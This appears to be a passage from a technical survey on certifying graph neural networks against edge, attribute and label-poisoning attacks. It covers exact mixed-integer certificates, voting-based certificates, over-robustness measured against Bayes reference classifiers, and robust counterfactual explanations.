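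A correct log proves only that the constraints have no solution, not that they describe the trained network. GNNev's constraint for the maximum, as printed, would be wrong for negative attributes. A second verifier with its own encoding can expose such errors. On Cora with three layers, GNNev and SCIP-MPNN both solved every node at budgets of 1, 2 and 5, and both found 2,544, 2,404 and 2,259 robust nodes, respectively. This agreement is some evidence that both encodings are right. It is weaker evidence about the solver, because Liu and colleagues ran both tools with Gurobi, and Lu and colleagues rejected the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN as faulty.

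## Witnesses in the training labels

Exact verifiers such as RobLight work on a network that is already trained, but checking a poisoning witness requires retraining. If an attacker changes the labels of a few training papers and leaves the words and citations alone, a candidate witness is a set of false labels. With 20 labelled nodes and two classes, there are 60,460 ways to flip at most six labels, and each needs its own training run.

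Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski found in 2024 that flipping a single training label could cut a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a reduced version of Cora-ML. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still describes such attacks on GNNs as underexplored. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues gave the first exact certificate against them in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). They replace the network with a mathematical model of a very wide one, where a short list of equations and inequalities describes the result of training.

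### A very wide network as a kernel machine

A gradient step on one labelled node also changes the network's output at other nodes. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly two nodes $i$ and $j$ affect each other in this way:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb E_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j\rangle\big].$$

Here $f_\theta(G)_i$ is the network's output at node $i$, and the average is over random starting weights. As the hidden layers get wider, each weight moves less during training, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant. The kernel depends on the graph, the attributes and the architecture but not on the labels, so $Q$ only has to be computed once for all possible sets of flips.

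With two classes, labels $y_i = \pm1$ and a soft-margin loss, training the infinitely wide network is equivalent to training a support vector machine (SVM) with $Q$ as its kernel. The SVM gives each of the $m$ labelled nodes a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$ by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\; -\sum_i \alpha_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i\alpha_j Q_{ij}.$$

Its score for a test node $t$ is $p_t = \sum_i y_i\alpha_i Q_{ti}$, and the sign of the score is the predicted class.

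Suppose there are three labelled nodes, $a$ and $b$ with label +1 and $c$ with label −1, and $C = 1$. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself, $a$ and $b$ have 0.5 with each other, and $c$ has 0 with both. Test node $t_1$ has kernel values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 with $a$, $b$ and $c$, and test node $t_2$ has 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. Retraining the SVM after each possible flip gives these results:

| Flipped label | $\alpha_a,\ \alpha_b,\ \alpha_c$ | Score of $t_1$ | Score of $t_2$ |
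|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ | 1, 1, 1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| $b$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| $c$ | 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Flipping $a$ is a witness against $t_1$, but flipping $b$ is not. If we kept the old weights, flipping $b$ would seem to be a witness, with a score of (2/3)(0.8 − 0.4) − 0.3 = −0.033. But retraining raises the weights of $a$ and $b$ to 1, which makes the score positive.

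### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

The attacker wants the labels $\tilde y$ that push $p_t$ furthest towards the other class, but $p_t$ depends on the weights that training produces for those labels. This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. For any fixed labels, the SVM's problem is convex, and weights solve it exactly when they satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore replace the inner optimisation with these conditions. For every labelled node $i$, some $u_i, v_i \ge 0$ must satisfy

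$$\tilde y_i\sum_j \tilde y_j\alpha_j Q_{ij} = 1 + u_i - v_i,\qquad u_i\alpha_i = 0,\qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the node's margin with respect to its own, possibly false, label. A node with weight 0 must have a margin of at least 1, a node with weight $C$ must have a margin of at most 1, and a node with a weight between 0 and $C$ must have a margin of exactly 1. When $b$ is flipped in the example, the margin of $a$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is below 1, so a weight of $C = 1$ is correct.

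What remains is to remove the products of variables, and this takes no approximation because at least one factor can always be reduced to a yes-or-no choice:

1. Each label is a binary choice between −1 and 1. If the attacker may flip $r$ labels, the budget is $\sum_i (1 - y_i\tilde y_i) \le 2r$, since each flip adds 2 to the sum.
2. A new variable $z_i$ stands for $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$. Its size can be at most $\alpha_i$. Two further limits, $\alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde y_i)$ and $\alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i)$, then force it to equal $\alpha_i$ when the label is 1 and $-\alpha_i$ when it is −1. Similar inequalities handle the products $\tilde y_i z_j$ in the first KKT condition.
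3. Two more binary variables per labelled node state whether $u_i$ or $\alpha_i$ is zero, and whether $v_i$ or $C-\alpha_i$ is zero. These are big-M constraints like those that exact verifiers use for ReLUs.

The resulting mixed-integer linear program has $3m$ binary variables and minimises $\operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\sum_i z_i Q_{ti}$, where $\hat p_t$ is the score after training on the clean labels. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is robust. If it is zero or negative, the prediction is non-robust, and the attack consists of the labels whose $\tilde y_i$ differs from $y_i$ in the optimal solution. To verify this witness for the kernel model, one trains an ordinary SVM on the altered labels and checks the sign of the score.

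For small problems, one could try every label set instead of solving the program. Sabanayagam and colleagues call this infeasible beyond one or two flips, which seems too pessimistic for 20 labels and two classes. At ten milliseconds per SVM, all 60,460 label sets with up to six flips would take about ten minutes, and each SVM gives the scores of all test nodes at once. The program becomes necessary when there are more labels and classes. In their test on all six classes of Citeseer, with 20 labelled papers per class, three flips already allow about 35 million label sets.

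That test uses one SVM per class, each separating its class from the rest, and the exact program has $3Km + K - 1$ binary variables for $K$ classes. A faster version bounds each class's score separately. It may choose different flips for different classes, so when it fails to certify a node, there may be no single label set that causes the failure. On Citeseer it was almost as tight as the exact program. On Cora-ML, where the exact program was too slow, it took around 20 minutes per node on average.

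### One test node or the whole test set

Both test nodes in the example are non-robust to one label flip, but no single flip changes both predictions. Certifying each node separately therefore certifies 0% of them as robust, while a collective certificate guarantees that half the predictions stay the same. Collective certificates suit poisoning because one training run usually produces the predictions for every test node.

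To compute this share exactly, Sabanayagam and colleagues add a binary variable for each test node, equal to 1 if the node's prediction changes, and maximise the sum of these variables. All test nodes share the same labels $\tilde y$ and weights $\alpha$, so the solution is one poisoned training set that changes as many predictions as possible. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 50 test nodes, the computation took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases, while certifying a single node took seconds to minutes.

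### What one flipped label can do

The Karate Club network records friendships in a university club that split in two. Sabanayagam and colleagues use it to show that a single label flip can lower a GCN's accuracy by 50%. They also tested SGC, a simplified GCN without ReLU. The flip changed most predictions in both models, but SGC was considerably more robust than the GCN.

The main experiments cover GCN, SGC, GraphSAGE, GIN, APPNP (a PageRank-based model), two GCNs with skip connections, and an ordinary network that ignores the edges. On two-class Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers per class and one flipped label, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the network that ignores the edges. These figures come from attacking each node separately. With four flips, no model had any robust predictions.

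Collective results were much higher. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stay the same under the worst single set of flips among 20 labels. CSBM is a set of random graphs with 200 nodes, and Polblogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs without attributes.

| Flips | Cora-ML, two classes: GCN | SGC | CSBM: GCN | SGC | Polblogs: GCN | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 93.5 | 73.2 | 95.6 |
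| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 42.4 | 89.6 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 82.3 | 42.0 | 68.4 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 67.0 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that a linear activation is at least as good as ReLU. That holds for SGC's average rank, but not at every budget. On CSBM, the GCN is 7 points ahead at six flips, and on a two-class graph of Wikipedia articles it is 6 points ahead when the attacker flips 15% of the labels. On Cora-ML, the differences are smaller than the variation between random splits, and with 50 test nodes a single node accounts for 2 points. The large gaps on CSBM and Polblogs at two and three flips are more convincing.

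On Cora-ML and Polblogs, the GCN's results hardly change from three or four flips to six, then collapse at ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on all their graphs, though not for every model, and do not identify the cause. A few flips may be enough to make the network predict the same class for almost every node. Nodes already assigned to that class would keep their predictions, and changing those would take many more flips.

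Using the edges made models more robust to weak attacks, as did denser connections and more links within classes. The pattern reversed against strong attacks. With ten flips on Cora-ML, the network without edges kept 17.2% of its predictions, twice as many as the GCN.

### Retraining a real network

All of these results are for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the main text bounds the difference from the SVM's output by an unknown constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The appendix gives a bound that shrinks faster, in proportion to $\ln w/w$. The factor $\ln w/\sqrt w$ is about 0.61 for 32 units and 0.22 for 1,000, but because the constant is unknown, nobody can say how wide a given network has to be. In an earlier version of the abstract, Sabanayagam and colleagues wrote that their certificates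 apply to any neural network, but the later version restricts this to sufficiently wide ones.

For a finite network, then, the label flips the program finds are only a candidate witness. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not report retraining any finite network with the flipped labels, so the published results do not show how often such flips change a finite network's prediction.

Checking a candidate set of label flips means training the network twice with the same starting weights, data order and settings, first on the clean labels and then on the altered ones, and comparing the predictions for the target. If they differ, the flips are a witness for that training procedure with that random seed. Another seed may give a different result, so a claim about the procedure needs many seeds. For instance, if the flips change the prediction in 17 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success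 rate is about 62% to 97%. A candidate may also fail on an ordinary GCN, even a very wide one, because the SVM corresponds to a soft-margin loss, whereas GCNs usually train with cross-entropy.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the infinite-width assumption by including every training step in the program. The weights after each step are variables, and constraints link them to the data and the previous weights. The optimal solution is then an exact worst-case attack on a finite model with a fixed seed and data order, and retraining on the poisoned data should reproduce its effect apart from rounding. But the program grows with every training step, and exact results so far cover only small linear models, not GNNs.

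### Certificates from a majority vote

Another way to certify against poisoning is to limit how much of the model each change can affect. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, present PGNNCert, which covers changes to edges, nodes and attributes. Its edge-based version assigns each edge to one of $S$ subgraphs using a hash function, which turns the edge's two node numbers into a fixed but random-looking number. It trains a separate GNN on each subgraph, and the $S$ networks vote on the prediction. Adding or deleting one edge alters only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote.

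If the winning class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the prediction is robust to

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb 1[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edge changes. The last term in the numerator is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is certain, unlike those from randomized smoothing, provided that training on an unchanged subgraph always gives the same network. With 50 subgraphs, the largest possible $P$ is 25. The vote lowered accuracy on Cora-ML from 73% for a single GCN to 68%.

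PGNNCert does not cover label flips, because all $S$ networks train on the same labels and one false label could change every vote. Changing a labelled node's attributes could also change every vote, because every network trains on those attributes. Li and colleagues exclude labelled nodes from insertion and deletion, and the guarantee seems to need the same restriction for attribute changes.

Suppose the vote is 28 to 22 and the winner also wins ties. Then $P = 3$, so four edge changes are too many to certify. But those changes flip the prediction only if they fall in four different subgraphs whose networks vote for the winner, and retraining moves all four votes to the runner-up. The certificate is computed from the vote counts alone, without checking whether any edge change would move a vote, so when it fails, it provides no altered graph to test.

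The gap was wide in an experiment on Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs. No prediction could have a certificate for 40 changes, yet an existing poisoning attack, Metattack, lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1% with that many. Li and colleagues do not describe adapting the attack to the vote, so a stronger one may exist. Checking any candidate attack would take fairly little computation, because four edge changes require retraining at most four of the networks.

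Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, narrow this gap for label flips when networks vote and each trains on its own share of the labels. They first compute how many flips each network needs before it changes its vote, then find the fewest total flips that would overturn the majority. If every network in a 28-to-22 vote needed five flips, overturning it would take 20, whereas counting votes alone guarantees safety only up to three. For infinitely wide networks and under certain conditions, they can compute the number of flips each network needs exactly in polynomial time. The flips they find then correspond to a real set of labels that overturns the vote, which is a witness that the vote is not robust. Their main tests are on images, and applying the method to a GNN would still require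 retraining finite networks.

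## When a flipped prediction is not an error

A witness proves that altering words, edges or training labels changes the network's output, but not that the output should have stayed the same. If a paper on theory loses all its links to theory papers and gains links to papers on neural networks, "neural networks" may now be the better answer, and a network that still predicts "theory" may be wrong.

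This problem seldom arises with images, because a person can see that both pictures show the same thing. Nobody can inspect a graph of thousands of nodes that way. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual budgets therefore allow many altered graphs on which the correct class has changed. They call a network over-robust if its prediction stays the same on such a graph.

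### Adversarial and over-robust examples

The definition needs a reference classifier that gives the correct class on any graph, altered or not. Suppose the network and the reference classifier agree on the clean graph. After a change, there are four possibilities:

| Correct class after the change | Network keeps its prediction | Network changes its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Correct | Adversarial example |
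| Different | Over-robust example | Correct, if there are only two classes |

An adversarial example in this stricter sense is a witness that also leaves the correct class unchanged. Searching for witnesses can't reveal over-robustness. A network that predicts the same class for every node has no witnesses, yet it is over-robust at every correctly classified node whose correct class the attacker can change.

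Robustness certificates also don't account for changes in the correct class. If the clean prediction is right and the correct class changes somewhere within the certified budget, the certificate proves that the network gives a wrong answer there, because it guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

### Synthetic graphs with a known best classifier

Real graphs have no reference classifier, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws 21 numerical attributes for it from a normal distribution centred on that class's mean. It links two nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives the same average numbers of same-class and different-class links as in Cora. $K$ is the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations.

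Each training graph has 1,000 nodes. Gosch and colleagues added one new node and tested whether the classifier labeled it correctly, repeating this 1,000 times on each of ten graphs for every value of $K$. Because they know the probabilities used to generate the graphs, they can use Bayes' rule to compute the new node's most likely class from its attributes, its links and the other nodes' labels. They use this Bayes classifier as the reference because no classifier can be right more often.

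Each link to a class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Suppose the classes are equally large and the new node has two links, both to its own class. The links alone then give odds of about 18 to 1 for that class. Deleting one of them, or adding a link to the other class, divides the odds by 4.2. Two changes therefore make the odds even, and the most likely class then depends only on the attributes. At $K=1$, classifying by attributes alone is right only 68% of the time, so two changes alter the most likely class for about a third of such nodes.

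If redirecting a link counts as one change, a budget of two is enough to replace this node's whole neighbourhood. If deletions and insertions count separately, the replacement takes four changes, which is exactly the budget of degree plus two in the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues. The new links then give odds of 18 to 1 against the original class, and few nodes have attributes that outweigh those odds.

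The simulations support this. The lower rows of the table give the percentage of test nodes whose correct class changes when the attacker uses the whole budget to add links to nodes in the other class.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=1.5$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without edges | 59.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best accuracy with edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
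| Class changes, budget 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Class changes, budget 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Class changes, budget 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Class changes, budget = degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Class changes, budget = degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

Suppose that at $K=1$ a network is certified at every node against a number of changes up to the node's degree plus two. Then for almost every node it classifies correctly, its prediction would be provably wrong on some admissible graph. This problem nearly disappears at $K=5$, where the attributes are enough to identify the class and the edges add little.

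### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Let $R(f)$ be the number of edge changes that network $f$'s prediction survives, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes. Let $R(f,g)$ be the same average, except that the count stops once the reference classifier $g$ changes its answer. The share of over-robustness is

$$R^{\mathrm{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

For example, suppose a node has two links and the budget allows four changes. A GCN keeps its prediction for the node through all four, while the Bayes classifier switches at the third. The node contributes 4/2 = 2 to $R(f)$ and 2/2 = 1 to $R(f,g)$. If it were the only node, half of the measured robustness would be over-robustness.

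To find such cases, Gosch and colleagues used a deliberately weak attack that links the target to the nodes of the other class whose attributes are most like the target's. With a budget equal to the degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The other GNNs they tested were also over-robust. All came close to the upper limit for this attack, which is the value for an ordinary network that ignores edges and so never changes its prediction.

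A likely reason is that GNNs receive the new neighbours' attributes but not their labels, whereas the Bayes classifier uses the labels. When Gosch and colleagues used label propagation to add the known labels to the GCN's predictions, its over-robustness fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy. So part of the original over-robustness came from missing information rather than poor use of the available information.

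The figure also depends on the attack. Under Nettack, the stronger attack from 2018, 11.4% of the same GCN's robustness was over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues found that accounting for changes in the correct class doesn't alter how networks rank under strong attacks, but can alter it under weak ones. They also stress that the usual budgets contain true adversarial examples as well as over-robust ones.

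Under the stricter definitions, accuracy and robustness do not conflict for a newly added node, because the Bayes classifier has the best possible accuracy and neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. This differs from the common claim that adversarial training and other defences reduce accuracy as they increase robustness. However, a classifier with neither kind of example isn't necessarily accurate. One that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer has neither, because both definitions require a correct prediction on the clean graph.

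The evidence for over-robustness on real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a paper with one link survived more than ten changes of the weak kind. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of predictions are over-robust, but they can't confirm it without a reference classifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues used strong attacks to flip the predictions for virtually all target nodes, with at most twice as many changes as each node had links. The two results are compatible because over-robustness requires only one altered graph on which the prediction wrongly stays the same, while a strong attack searches for graphs on which it changes.

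### Budgets meant to keep the class fixed

Global budgets allow the largest changes to a single node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out that a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average paper in the dataset has 5.68 links. The 798 appears to count every edge in both directions, but even 400 changes could completely rewire many neighbourhoods. Their attack, LR-BCD, is the first to target many nodes at once while limiting both the changes at each node and the total.

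A local limit prevents the most extreme rewiring, but it preserves the correct class only if it is small enough. A limit equal to the node's degree still let the correct class change for 55% of nodes at $K=1$. A limit of a quarter of the links is safer for well-connected nodes, but for a node with two links it comes to half a change. Rounding down excludes the node from the attack, and rounding up lets the attacker delete half its links.

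Another approach is to keep some property of the whole graph fixed, as Zügner and colleagues did with the distribution of degrees. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues show why this fails. If one link joins $i$ and $j$, both in one class, and another joins $u$ and $v$, both in the other, they can be replaced with links from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. All four nodes keep their degrees, but each loses a neighbour of its own class and gains one of the other. Repeating the swap can turn a graph whose links mostly join nodes of the same class into one whose links mostly join nodes of different classes.

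The idea still appears in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), which presents a bound on the change in homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar, as a formal guarantee that its attack is stealthy. But the bound applies to an average over the whole graph, which hardly changes when one paper in a citation graph of thousands has both its links replaced.

Schuchardt and colleagues also give different edits different weights when counting them against the attacker's budget. On Cora-ML, increasing the weight of added edges allowed many more of a smoothed GCN's predictions to be certified at the same budget, while changing the weight of deleted edges made almost no difference. The smoothing noise probably contributed to this, since it deleted edges with probability 0.8 and added them with probability 0.001. But increasing the weight of added words had a similar effect on the certificate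 for word changes, which uses no noise.

Weighting link additions and deletions separately describes an attacker's effort better, but it doesn't by itself ensure that a node's correct class stays the same. In the synthetic graphs, adding a link to the other class and deleting a link to the node's own class shift the odds between the two classes equally, however much effort each edit takes.

Where a reference classifier exists, one can check the class directly. *AHSG* (2024) does this on synthetic graphs and reports that its own attack changed fewer of the Bayes classifier's predictions than the attacks it was compared with. The same check would be possible for certificates. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) already uses graphs of this type with $K=1.5$, where good predictions need both edges and attributes.

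### When the right answer changes in a known way

For some tasks, we know how certain changes to the input should change the output even though we don't know the right output itself. If a drone's camera image rotates, the predicted flight path should rotate with it. If someone renumbers the nodes of a graph, each predicted class should move to the node's new number. Schuchardt and colleagues call such tasks group equivariant and build this knowledge into the definition of robustness. A prediction $f(x)$ is robust if

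$$\max_{x'\,:\,d_{\mathrm{in}}(x,x')\le\epsilon}\;\max_{g}\; d_{\mathrm{out}}\big(f(x),\; g^{-1}\bullet f(g\bullet x')\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $x'$ is an input within distance $\epsilon$ of the clean input $x$, and $g$ is any of the known transformations, such as a renumbering. Applying $g^{-1}$ to the output undoes the transformation before the comparison. For node classification, $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ counts changed predictions, and $\delta = 0$ allows none.

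A GNN's predictions don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, and Schuchardt and colleagues prove that for such models the new definition of robustness is equivalent to the ordinary one. An existing certificate for up to five edge changes therefore also covers any graph that differs by at most five changes after renumbering, even if most entries of the adjacency matrix differ. Deciding whether a graph is that close is NP-hard in general, but the certificate doesn't require this check.

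Under the definition, however, a witness always remains valid, because $g$ may leave the input unchanged. For example, suppose three nodes with identical attributes form a path, $a$–$b$–$c$, and the task is to find the middle one. Deleting the edge between $b$ and $c$ and adding one between $a$ and $c$ puts $a$ in the middle, so a network is right to change its predictions for $a$ and $b$. Yet with a budget of two edge changes, these predictions are non-robust under the definition.

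This definition corrects the distance measure for known symmetries, but it doesn't specify when a few new citations change a paper's topic. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that definitions based on the correct labels are hard to apply in practice, since those labels are usually unknown outside simple synthetic data or studies with human participants.

### Flips as explanations

A flip that isn't an error still shows what the prediction depended on. If deleting two citations changes a paper's predicted topic, those citations were necessary for the original prediction, given the rest of the graph. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it is valid whether or not the new prediction is correct.

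Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, use the word "witness" for something else, namely a part of the original graph that explains a prediction. A subgraph is a $k$-robust counterfactual witness if it meets three conditions:

- It is factual, meaning that the network gives the same prediction from the subgraph alone.
- It is counterfactual, meaning that removing the subgraph's edges from the full graph changes the prediction.
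- Both remain true, for the same predicted class, after any change to at most $k$ node pairs outside the subgraph.

The second condition gives a witness in the sense used so far, if the attack model allows all those edges to be deleted. The third condition also requires a proof of robustness, because the original prediction must stay the same under every permitted change outside the subgraph.

Suppose a network adds up the scores of a target and its neighbours and predicts class A if the total is positive. The target scores −0.2, and its neighbours $x$, $y$ and $z$ score 3, 1 and −2, for a total of 1.8. The link to $x$ is a factual explanation, because keeping only that link gives 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, which is still positive. It is also counterfactual, because removing it leaves −1.2. Now suppose one other link may be deleted, but none added ($k=1$). If the link to $z$ is deleted, removing the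 link to $x$ leaves 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the prediction stays at A and the link to $x$ is no longer counterfactual. The links to $x$ and $y$ together are a robust explanation, because removing both leaves −2.2, or −0.2 if the link to $z$ is also deleted, and the prediction flips in either case. A robust explanation can thus be larger than the smallest change that flips the prediction.

Checking the first two conditions takes a few runs of the network. Qiu and colleagues prove that checking the third is NP-hard, using the same Link Building problem that makes global budgets hard for PageRank-based models. Finding a suitable subgraph is coNP-hard. The whole graph always qualifies because there is nothing outside it to change, but it doesn't help explain the prediction.

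For PageRank-based models with a limit on the changes at each node, they give a polynomial-time test based on policy iteration. The test can reject valid subgraphs, because it rejects a subgraph whenever the worst case it finds uses more than $k$ changes. It can also accept invalid ones, because the underlying lemma requires only that the prediction on the full graph stays the same under the worst change. The link to $x$ meets that requirement, since deleting either of the other links leaves the total positive, but it isn't a 1-robust witness. The signs are the same with PageRank weights in place of the plain sum.

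The main experiment used a three-layer GCN on Citeseer, with 20 test nodes and $k=20$. It compared the method, RoboGExp, with two existing tools that don't guarantee robustness:

| | RoboGExp | CF² | CF-GNNExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the explanation after disturbing the graph | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Predictions lost when the explanation is removed | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Predictions lost when only the explanation is kept | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
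| Size of the explanation | 66 | 132 | 78 |

RoboGExp's explanations were smaller and more stable than the others. True robust counterfactual witnesses would score exactly 1 in the second row and 0 in the third. Qiu and colleagues attribute RoboGExp's shortfall to test nodes for which no useful witness exists. The results also don't prove robustness for $k=20$. For a GCN, the general method has to try every possible set of changes, and Citeseer has more than $10^{50}$ sets of 20 edges.

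In one case study by Qiu and colleagues, the flipped prediction is correct. A paper on quantum computing is labeled "Physics" until computer-science papers begin to cite it, and the GCN then predicts "Computer Science". Qiu and colleagues treat this as a change in the true label, and RoboGExp finds a new explanation made up mostly of computer-science citations. Neither label is among the six Citeseer classes they list, so the case is better read as an illustration than as a test result. The new citations would still be a witness that the old prediction was not robust, even though the new prediction is correct.

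### What to report with a witness

The number of changes is hard to interpret without the target's degree. Deleting one link removes half the neighbourhood of a node with two links, but only a twentieth of the neighbourhood of a node with 20. A report should therefore give the target's degree and the separate numbers of additions and deletions, counted after undoing any changes that the flip doesn't need. It should also give the classes of the neighbours that the target gained or lost, if known.

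Whether a flip is an error also depends on where the edits are. In the synthetic graphs, where all the other labels are known, the correct class of a new node depends only on its own attributes and links. If the clean prediction was right, a flip caused by edits elsewhere is certainly an error. On a real graph most labels are unknown, so edits elsewhere may carry some information about the target's class, but a flip is still more clearly an error than when the attacker has rewired the target itself. A flip is also less clearly an error when the attacker has edited the target's own words, because deleting a dozen technical terms from a short paper may change its topic.

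The report should also state whether the clean prediction matched the true label, since flipping a wrong prediction may correct it. For example, it might read "one of 20 links deleted, at a neighbour of the target; clean prediction correct". If an adversarial example makes four changes to a target with two links, the report needs a separate argument that the correct class stayed the same.
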